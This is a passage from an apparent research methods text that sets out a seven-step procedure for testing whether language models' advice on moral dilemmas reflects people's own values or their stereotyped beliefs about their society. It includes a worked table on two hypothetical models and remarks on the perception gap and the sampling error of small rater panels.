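An evaluation that follows from all this would have seven steps.

1. **Choose the claim.** Decide before collecting data whether the model is supposed to match what people value or what they think their society values.
2. **Choose the dilemmas.** Draw them at random from a larger pool, not from those where the models differ most. Describe the options briefly and without local brands or place names. Add about ten calibration items for each topic, including some on which the actual and the perceived majority differ.
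3. **Recruit the raters.** Use a random sample if possible, and otherwise set quotas for age, sex, education and region. If weighting makes 300 people worth 200, the standard error for a 60/40 split is about 3.5 points. At the $8 an hour that Agarwal and colleagues paid, 300 people would cost $1,200 for half an hour each, before the platform's fees. Publish who they were.
4. **Ask both questions.** Have each rater say what they would do, and then estimate how many of 100 adults in the country would do the same. Reverse the order for half of the raters to see whether one answer influences the other.
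5. **Calibrate.** Compare the raters' answers and estimates with the survey results. Weight their own answers, and correct their estimates only if the correction also works on items left out of it.
6. **Collect the models' responses.** Generate at least 100 for each dilemma, spread over several wordings, some of which allow a neutral answer. Have people who don't know which model wrote a response, or what the raters said, record what it advises.
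7. **Report three numbers.** The *own-view match* is 100 minus the distance between the model's responses and the raters' own answers. The *typicality match* is 100 minus the distance between the model's responses and the raters' average estimate. The third number is the typicality match minus the own-view match.

The table applies the last step to two models in the promotion example, where 60% of people would apply but people believe only 35% would.

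| Model | Advises applying | Own-view match | Typicality match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% of the time | 95 | 80 | −15 |
| B | 30% of the time | 70 | 95 | +25 |

Model B would score best if the researcher reported only typicality. The positive difference shows that it is closer to what people believe their society values than to what they value themselves. Whether or not that belief is a national stereotype, the model misrepresents the majority.

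The difference cannot exceed the perception gap, which is 25 points here. On a topic where people judge their compatriots correctly, every model will have a difference of about zero, even one that has learned only stereotypes. Researchers should report the perception gap alongside the three numbers, because only dilemmas where the gap is large can reveal a stereotyped model.

A small panel would also make accurate models look more stereotyped than they are. People's own answers vary more than their estimates of others' answers, so the own-view target has more sampling error. With 35 randomly chosen raters, a model that exactly matched the population's values would appear about 7 points off on average, while one that exactly matched the perceived norm would appear less than 3 points off. With the equivalent of 200 raters, these errors fall to about 3 points and 1 point.
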